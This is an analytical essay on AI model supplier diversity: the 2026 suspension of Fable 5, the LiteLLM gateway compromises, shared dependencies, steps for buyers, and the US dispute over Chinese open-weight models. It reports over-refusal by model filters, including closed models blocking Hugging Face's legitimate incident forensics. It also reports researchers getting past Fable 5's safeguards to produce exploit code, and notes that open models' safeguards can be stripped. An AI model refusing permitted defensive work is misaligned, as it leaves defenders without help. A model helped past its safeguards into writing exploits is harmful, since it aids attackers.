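### Nineteen days without Fable 5

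Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12, the US government ordered the company to deny both models to foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company had to disable both models for every customer. Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

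The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic objected that other models could do the same. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the exploit. Customers lost access whether or not the order was justified.

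Having a second host did not help, because Amazon also removed the models from Bedrock at Anthropic's request. GitHub withdrew Fable 5 from its Copilot coding assistant. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on July 1. The cloud companies followed soon afterwards. The suspension lasted about nineteen days, roughly the total downtime over ten years for a service that is unavailable 0.5% of the time.

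The damage was probably limited because customers had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days. They could also go back to Anthropic's older models, which the order didn't cover. A company that had spent a year building a product around a single model would have had much more to replace.

A second American closed API would also have helped, but it is a less reliable backup than it seems, even though a different company owns it, because the same government can restrict both suppliers at once. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A local copy would have kept running, although a company using a Chinese model would also have to watch for American restrictions on Chinese models.

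Fable 5 also behaved differently when it came back. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and passed them to the older Opus 4.8 instead. A customer returning to a model after a suspension should therefore rerun its tests before moving work back.

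### Refusal of legitimate security work

Developers block some harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic, for example, says it set Fable 5's filters to block requests that are probably safe but have a small chance of being harmful. This makes misuse harder but can leave legitimate users without help.

Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026 while investigating an intrusion into its own systems. It wanted AI agents to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company first tried leading models behind commercial APIs. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that the first model Hugging Face tried came from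 one of the leading American AI companies, which Hugging Face did not name.

The team then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, on its own servers to work out the sequence of the attack, identify which credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept stolen passwords and the attacker's data from leaving its systems.

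Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it gains from a story in which one succeeds where closed models fail. But it described the refusals as a gap to plan for and said they were not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. One incident also can't show how often closed models refuse defenders. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. Sacks was arguing against limits on American models, so his claim is weaker evidence than Hugging Face's account of its own work.

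A security team could instead arrange special access to a closed model in advance. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. But the June order cut off Mythos 5 too, and selected American organizations regained access first. For a team that must not lose such a tool during an attack, a local model is a useful addition even if less capable. The team should test it on old incident logs first, because open-weight models can refuse requests too.

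### Dependencies that several models share

Counting suppliers overstates a company's protection if those suppliers depend on the same things. Suppose a company divides its work equally among ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Its effective number of models, counted by developer, is 3. If Claude and Grok both ran entirely in one data centre, the effective number for outages there would be 1.8. This is a worst case, because Anthropic has other data centres. If requests to all three services passed through the same switching software, the effective number for a failure of that software would be 1.

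Hosts can also share a weakness if they use the same chips. One of the 2025 bugs in Claude involved the compiler that translates the model's calculations into instructions for Google's TPU processors. A second host with other processors avoided the bug. Hosts that all use Nvidia processors could share a similar bug, even when they run different models.

Companies that use open weights may depend on Hugging Face more than they realize. Software that downloads a model from the site every time a server starts will fail if the site is down, and it will install a tampered model if someone has altered the file. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models in the July intrusion. A company can protect itself by keeping its own copy of the model and recording its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file does.

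#### The LiteLLM compromises

Many companies use a gateway, a program that receives each request and sends it to one of several model providers. A gateway makes it easier to switch providers, but it also holds the access keys for all of them. In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a gateway with about 23 million downloads a week.

The first attack came on March 24. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explained in *Security Townhall Updates* that a compromised security scanner had probably given the attackers LiteLLM's publishing credentials. Two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes on PyPI, the main site for Python software. In August the security firm Hudson Rock linked 153 gigabytes of data stolen through the attack to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack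 this year* (2026).

On October 21 an attacker used the GitHub accounts of three LiteLLM engineers, one to change the release process, another to approve the release and the third to delete the records. The malicious version was on PyPI for 104 minutes. At LiteLLM's average rate, users would have downloaded about 240,000 copies of the gateway in that time, though many of those would have been older versions. The malware ran whenever Python started, even if the application never used LiteLLM, and it looked for cloud passwords and AI providers' keys.

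A digital signature gave no protection, because LiteLLM's own release system had built, signed and published the malicious version, as LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged. A company that waited a day before installing new versions would have avoided both attacks, because PyPI stopped offering the bad versions in less than two hours each time. But it would also have received genuine security fixes a day late.

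If someone steals a gateway's keys, the company has to cancel them all and can lose every fallback at once. A simple precaution is to keep a separate key for one provider outside the gateway, along with a tested way of reaching that provider directly.

Gateways also have outages. One that is down 0.1% of the time adds nearly 9 hours of downtime a year. Two independent services behind it would be down at the same time for only 13 minutes a year, so the total is about 9 hours. That is still much less than the 44 hours with one service and no gateway.

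### Keeping a fallback ready

Tech Trenches argues that a company cannot rely on a backup model named in a configuration file until that model has passed the company's own tests. Prompts written for one model may work badly on another, so a second model family needs its own prompts and regular testing. It often needs a second contract as well. To prepare for outages, Tech Trenches recommends adding a second host in a different region before adding a model from a second developer.

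A local model also needs hardware. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assumed, $1.50 to $3.00 per processor-hour, renting an eight-processor server all year costs about $105,000 to $210,000, while renting it only for a four-hour test each month costs $600 to $1,200 a year. But a company that rents only for tests would have to find processors in an emergency, when others may want them too. For a hospital or a bank, permanent capacity may be worth the cost for a few essential tasks.

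### Suppliers to financial firms

Banks and insurers already have some suppliers in common. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that the top three model suppliers accounted for 44% of the model suppliers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. The top three cloud suppliers accounted for 73%. Outside suppliers provided about a third of the firms' uses of AI, up from 17% in 2022.

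With a 44% share for the top three, the effective number of model suppliers is between about 5 and 15, depending on how the shares are split. This is only a rough guide to the risk, because the survey counted how often firms named a supplier, not how much work each supplier did, and foundation models accounted for only 17% of the uses. The larger cloud figure suggests that some firms with different model suppliers may still share a host.

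When a widely used supplier fails, its customers can also overload the supplier they switch to. Menlo Ventures estimated in mid-2025 that Anthropic accounted for 32% of model use by businesses in general, and OpenAI for 25%. If Anthropic's services failed and every customer switched to OpenAI, OpenAI's load would rise to 2.3 times its normal level. A bank that tested its fallback would not find this problem, because other banks would not be switching at the same time. A financial regulator could look for it by asking each bank which supplier it would switch to and adding up the answers.

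## Choosing measures that increase diversity

Before choosing a measure, a buyer or regulator has to decide whether harm comes when any model fails or only when all of them do. Suppose each separately built model has a 2% chance of a grave flaw, independently of the others:

| Number of models | At least one has the flaw | All have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 5 | 9.6% | About 3 in a billion |
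| 10 | 18.3% | About 1 in 10¹⁷ |

Having more models helps a hospital that can switch between them, because it is safe as long as one of them works. But an attacker needs only one model that will help with cyberattacks, and having more models available makes it easier to find one.

The last column is too optimistic, because separately built models share some causes of failure. If a quarter of the 2% comes from a cause that affects every model, such as poisoned web pages, the chance that all five are flawed is about 0.5%. The chance that at least one is flawed falls slightly, to 7.8%.

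### When another model does more good than harm

Suppose society suffers harm *a* if at least one model is flawed, and additional harm *b* if all of them are. Each model is flawed with probability *p*, and two models are both flawed with probability *j*. Adding a second model raises the chance that at least one is flawed by *p* − *j*, and lowers the chance that all are flawed by the same amount. The second model therefore reduces expected harm whenever *b* is greater than *a*, and the similarity between the two models affects only the size of the reduction.

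A third model is harder to justify on these grounds. If each model independently has a 2% chance of being flawed, adding a third raises the chance of at least one flaw from 3.96% to 5.88%, while the chance that all are flawed falls by only 0.039 percentage points. The third model reduces expected harm only if *b* is more than 49 times *a*. A government that already has several good upstream models may therefore gain more by making them less alike than by paying for another of the same kind.

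### Why people disagree about open weights

The two kinds of harm explain much of the argument over open weights. In July 2026, 25 companies and organizations signed Nvidia's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which raised the concern that all the available models could fail together, warning that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was concerned about the danger from any one model, and replied that developers cannot withdraw weights after releasing them and can hardly monitor how people use them. Both statements are true, and the signatories acknowledged that nobody can recall released weights.

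The relevant number for misuse is the total number of capable open-weight models ever released, since old ones remain available. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China reported in November that anyone with a few thousand dollars for computing can strip the safeguards from an open model made by Zhipu AI. In September, an American developer had found that this model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

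Some of the disagreement is factual. The signatories think broad access helps defenders find and fix vulnerabilities. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where an attacker might make a virus quickly but developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The answer may differ between cybersecurity and biology, so evidence from one doesn't settle the question for the other.

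Safety testing before release can reduce both the chance that at least one model has a grave flaw and the chance that all of them do. If testing cuts each model's chance of such a flaw from 2% to 1%, the chance that at least one of ten models has one falls from 18.3% to 9.6%. Anthropic wants mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for less capable ones. Tech Policy Press published a similar argument against both banning open models and exempting them from rules that reduce risk. Testing adds to a developer's fixed costs, so a badly designed requirement could reduce the number of developers.

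### Steps for a buyer

A buyer usually wants a second model either to check the first or to replace it during an outage, and the best choice can differ. In the insurer example, model A gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong and model B gets 120 wrong. Both fail on 61 of the claims and give the same wrong answer on 37. Suppose a third model, C, gets 150 wrong but shares only 30 failures with A, with the same wrong answer on 18. B would make fewer errors as a replacement, but comparing A's answers with C's would expose more of A's errors.

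C is the better checker because it would leave 18 mistakes unnoticed, compared with 37 for B. But C disagrees with A on 202 claims, compared with 122 for B, so the insurer would have to review 80 more claims to catch 19 more mistakes, or about four reviews for each one. If the insurer needs to replace A when it is down, B is better because it makes fewer mistakes on its own.

1. Test candidates on the company's own cases and choose by joint failures. The main cost is establishing the right answers. If an expert needs five minutes per case, 1,000 cases take 83 hours. The company can reuse them for later models as long as it keeps them private.

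2. Ask each supplier which base model it uses, which models' outputs it trained on, and where the product runs. Put the answers in the contract, along with a duty to give notice of changes. This costs mainly legal time, though some suppliers will refuse or charge more. A company also needs a list of what its own engineers use. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families on which it had spent at least $5,000 each.

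3. Test the switch with real work. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, so a switch that exists only on paper may be useless in an emergency. Routing 1% of routine requests to the second model keeps its prompts and connections in working order. For Airbnb, whose Chinese models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day, that would be 800 a day. The cost is the engineering work, plus somewhat worse service on those requests if the second model is weaker.

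4. Keep a runnable copy of an open model if the licence allows it, and save the licence with the weights. Storage is cheap. At two cents per gigabyte a month, Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes cost about $31 a month. Running it is expensive, because the 64 processors in Mozilla's configuration would rent for $96 to $192 an hour, or about $840,000 to $1.7 million a year. Most companies would do better to keep a smaller model for their essential tasks and test it regularly.

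A small company with low-stakes uses may reasonably stop after the second step. The full set makes sense for a company that would be seriously harmed if its model failed for a week, or if two models approved the same mistake.

### Comparing the options for governments

Governments can influence how many upstream models are in use, how alike they are, and how much damage their shared failures do, but few measures improve all three.

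| Measure | Number of upstream models | Likeness | Shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public models trained from scratch | Rises if people use them | Falls if their data or methods differ | Fall for users who adopt one as a check or backup |
| Lineage disclosure | Little direct effect | Little direct effect | Fall if buyers act on the information |
| Duty to publish weights | Uncertain, because it encourages both adaptation and learning | Architectures probably become more alike | Outages at one host matter less, but repairs are slower |
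| Supervision of critical suppliers | Unchanged, or lower if compliance is costly | Little effect | Become rarer or shorter |
| Competition law | Can prevent a fall | Little effect | Fall where customers can switch |
| Limits on foreign weights | Falls for domestic users | Probably rises | Depends on the flaw and on what replaces the weights |

#### Public models

A government can add an upstream model directly by paying to pretrain one. The larger version of Switzerland's Apertus, which two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than for Kimi K2.5. At the rental prices Denain and Wu assumed, the final run would cost $8 million to $35 million. The same method gives $1.4 million to $6.5 million for Olmo 3, a 32-billion-parameter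 model that the nonprofit AI2 trained on about 6 trillion tokens.

Getting people to use such models is the harder task. The mid-2025 estimates for the business market imply an effective number of about 4.7 developers. A new public model with 1% of the market, taken evenly from the others, would raise that to 4.8, and one with 5% would raise it to 5.1. Governments could help by using public models in their own services. AI Singapore's plan to build on Apertus could also bring that model to users who would not have chosen it directly.

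A public model will not add much variety if its developers use the same web text and methods as everyone else. Apertus and Olmo have an advantage because their developers publish the training data, so outsiders can check the overlap. A government could also tie funding to difference. For example, it could test how often each candidate fails on the same tasks as the most widely used models, and pay more for a model that succeeds where they fail. Otherwise developers will mainly compete on general benchmarks, which reward similar models.

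The US House committees proposed a national open-weight initiative. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that the initiative would combine public computing power, shared testing facilities and "lawful access" to leading American models for training. The computing power would help more developers pretrain models. But access to the leading models for training amounts to authorized distillation, which could give the new open models the same mistakes as the closed ones. The shared public datasets requested in the July letter would make pretraining cheaper, but they would also make training data more alike.

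#### Lineage disclosure

Buyers can't choose separate models unless they know which model each application uses, and disclosing this costs little compared with training a model. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the House committees recommended an AI bill of materials. A bill of materials lists a product's components, so one for AI could name the base model beneath each application.

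The Trump administration has considered a narrower rule that would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. NDTV's *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story from November 18, describes the rule as a way to discourage such use without new restrictions. The rule would do little for diversity, because customers still wouldn't learn whether two products share an American model, and companies might respond by moving to the same few American suppliers.

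A useful rule would cover every country and require developers to name the base model, any teacher models and the main hosts. Regulators could check claims about the base model by testing the weights, but they would have to rely on records and penalties for claims about distillation.

#### The EU's rules for open models

The EU's AI Act gives developers an incentive to release models openly and requires some disclosure. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare this documentation unless the model is above the Act's threshold for systemic risk.

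To qualify for the exemption, a developer has to release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and publish the weights and information about the architecture and use. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses, so Kimi K3's rule for large hosts would probably disqualify it. The exemption gives developers a reason to choose a permissive licence, but it saves them only paperwork, which costs little compared with pretraining. It is therefore unlikely to change the number of upstream models much.

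The training-data summary may be more useful for assessing diversity, because developers of both open and closed models must publish one. In the Commission's template, developers list the main web domains they collected data from and the AI models that generated any synthetic training data. Comparing two models' summaries can't show exactly how much text the models share, but it can reveal that the same AI model generated training data for both.

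The guidelines also treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Cursor would meet this threshold with Composer 2, since Kimi K2.5 accounted for only about a quarter of the total computing. A company that fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1/360 of the original computing would not. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but an assessor shouldn't use it to count upstream models, because Composer 2 could still have flaws from Kimi K2.5.

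Requiring companies to publish weights would go much further than the AI Act does. It would usually raise welfare in the two-period model of openness, but it could reduce the number of upstream models if companies adapted the published weights instead of pretraining their own models. A government that wants more upstream models should therefore prioritize publishing methods over publishing weights. This would also avoid making a dangerous model permanently available.

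#### Supervision and competition law

Supervision is meant to make a supplier fail less often, not to reduce the number of companies that depend on it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act lets financial regulators directly oversee technology companies that they designate as critical. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist AI developer. Regulators could oversee developers whose models many banks use in the same way, and require incident reports and joint exercises in which several banks switch suppliers at once.

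If supervision cuts the chance of a grave flaw in a single model from 2% to 1%, it halves both the risk of total failure and the risk that at least one model is flawed. Adding a second model reduces the risk of total failure much more, provided the two are really different, but increases the risk that at least one is flawed. Supervision is therefore the better choice where any failure is serious or where alternative models would share most of their flaws.

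Competition authorities can stop the number of foundation models from falling. When SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, one of Moonshot's most important American customers joined a company that makes its own models, Grok. The purchase may not reduce diversity, since Cursor had already begun training a model with SpaceXAI. But an authority reviewing such a deal should ask what model the smaller company would otherwise have trained, and whether its customers will still be able to choose rival models. It should also check which base models the companies' products use, because two competing applications built on Moonshot's Kimi can fail together.

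### The American dispute over Chinese weights

American officials considered limits on Chinese models before Kimi K3 came out. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several ideas from 2025. One idea was for the Commerce Department to put Chinese developers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would effectively cut off American access without a licence. The White House also considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked these plans. In June 2026 a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026).

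Kimi K3's release and the accusation that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable revived the idea. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, called ordinary distillation vital to open innovation but large-scale covert distillation unacceptable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were possible responses. Moonshot attributed K3's performance to its own architectural changes. Officials also worried about cybersecurity, although British and American government testers found K3's cyber skills well below those of other leading models.

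#### The letter and Anthropic's reply

The letter of July 24 was a response to this campaign, although it didn't mention China, as the think tank CNAS (2026) pointed out. Its first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. They defended open models and asked governments to deal with unlawful copying through targeted rules and to give start-ups and researchers access to more computing power. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*.

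Anthropic did not sign. In its July 27 statement, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models and that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals or the Chinese military. He agreed with the signatories about competition and customers' control, but he wanted stricter limits on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests.

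The New York Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately lobbied for restrictions on Chinese open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The reported lobbying doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei's statement, because a company can seek restrictions on some open-weight models without seeking a ban on all of them. It is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's signature on the letter. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell exactly what either company asked for.

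Both sides had money at stake. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that even a signatory like Replit, a coding company that doesn't make its own models, benefits from cheaper models. Anthropic and OpenAI would face less pressure on prices if Chinese models disappeared. These interests are a reason to check the arguments but don't make either side wrong.

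#### How the proposed ban ended

The administration backed away from a ban after the industry protested. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, summarizing New York Times reporting, says officials decided to focus on making American models more competitive. On August 4 the White House told companies that its voluntary testing programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Amodei, who had said he didn't want a ban, had wanted such tests. The programme's rules also bar any interpretation that would restrict open models after release, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported.

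The Department of Homeland Security did put a narrower limit into effect, barring DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies in an order it published on October 20. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates the order to June 26, while Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) dates it to July 24. The order is also a lineage rule, because agencies must remove other companies' products developed with DeepSeek's models, and many contractors must look for such products and report any they find within three business days.

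The order is easier to defend than a general ban, because an agency that holds sensitive data has reason to worry about hidden flaws in any model and has other models to choose from. But much of the department's reasoning concerned data sent to servers in China, and that risk largely disappears when an agency runs the weights on its own machines.

In November the House committees proposed extending the exclusion to all Chinese models in federal systems and contracts. They compared the models to equipment from Huawei, which Congress had to spend $5 billion to remove from American networks. Their strongest point was that models derived from the Chinese ones are harder to trace than equipment. They had less evidence that the models contain hidden flaws. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, called that part of their case "a bit handwavy" and noted that DoorDash already treated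 its models' output as untrusted.

### What a ban would do to the count

A ban on Chinese models would make the models of at least a dozen developers unavailable to law-abiding American users. The change in the effective number would depend on how much those users rely on these models. Uren reports that in August 2026, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

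Suppose Chinese models had 45% of those requests, split equally among five developers, and three other open developers had 5% each. Suppose also that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google split the remaining 40% in the proportions that Menlo Ventures estimated for mid-2025. The adjusted column below uses the RewardBench correlations between judges' errors to measure similarity.

| Where users of Chinese models go | Effective number of developers | Adjusted for likeness |
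|---|---|---|
| No ban | 9.7 | 4.0 |
| All to other open models | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| To all remaining models in proportion | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| All to closed models | 3.9 | 2.1 |

A ban would thus cut the effective number by 40% to 60%, or by roughly 20% to 50% after the adjustment. The loss would be smallest if users moved to other open models, so its size depends heavily on the quality of the American alternatives. These figures apply only to a market like OpenRouter's, whose customers use open models unusually often. In a market with Menlo Ventures' shares, where Chinese models had perhaps 5% of use, the effective number would fall only from about 4.7 to 4.2.

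The ban would do little to prevent misuse, because criminals would keep the weights they had and could download more from abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* also considered a ban on downloadable weights nearly impossible to enforce. The ban would reduce American businesses' exposure to a hidden trigger in a Chinese model, but it would make them depend more on the remaining suppliers. If officials found such a trigger, banning that model and its derivatives would address the danger while reducing diversity much less.

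#### Limits on supply

Restrictions on training can reduce the number of upstream models even if using them stays legal. China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on some AI technologies on October 16, 2026. Exporters must register immediately, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), but it is unclear what counts as exporting a model. If publishing weights counts, buyers elsewhere could lose access to future Chinese models even without an American ban.

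The United States has restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. The rule took effect on November 19, and VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some existing operators need permission to continue after February 17, 2027. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on these centres than developers that also use Chinese chips do.

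The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports early signs of the effect. Zhipu AI has delayed GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model. Sources blamed the delay partly on American developers' defences against distillation and said the chip rule could prolong it. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to at least a year if it loses all its overseas computing.

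Stopping distillation could make Chinese and American models less alike, although it also slows development. Limiting computing power, by contrast, mainly reduces the number of new base models, and may lead developers to build more derivatives of old ones. A government that limits computing power for military reasons should count the loss of diversity as a drawback, and could offset some of it by funding pretraining elsewhere.
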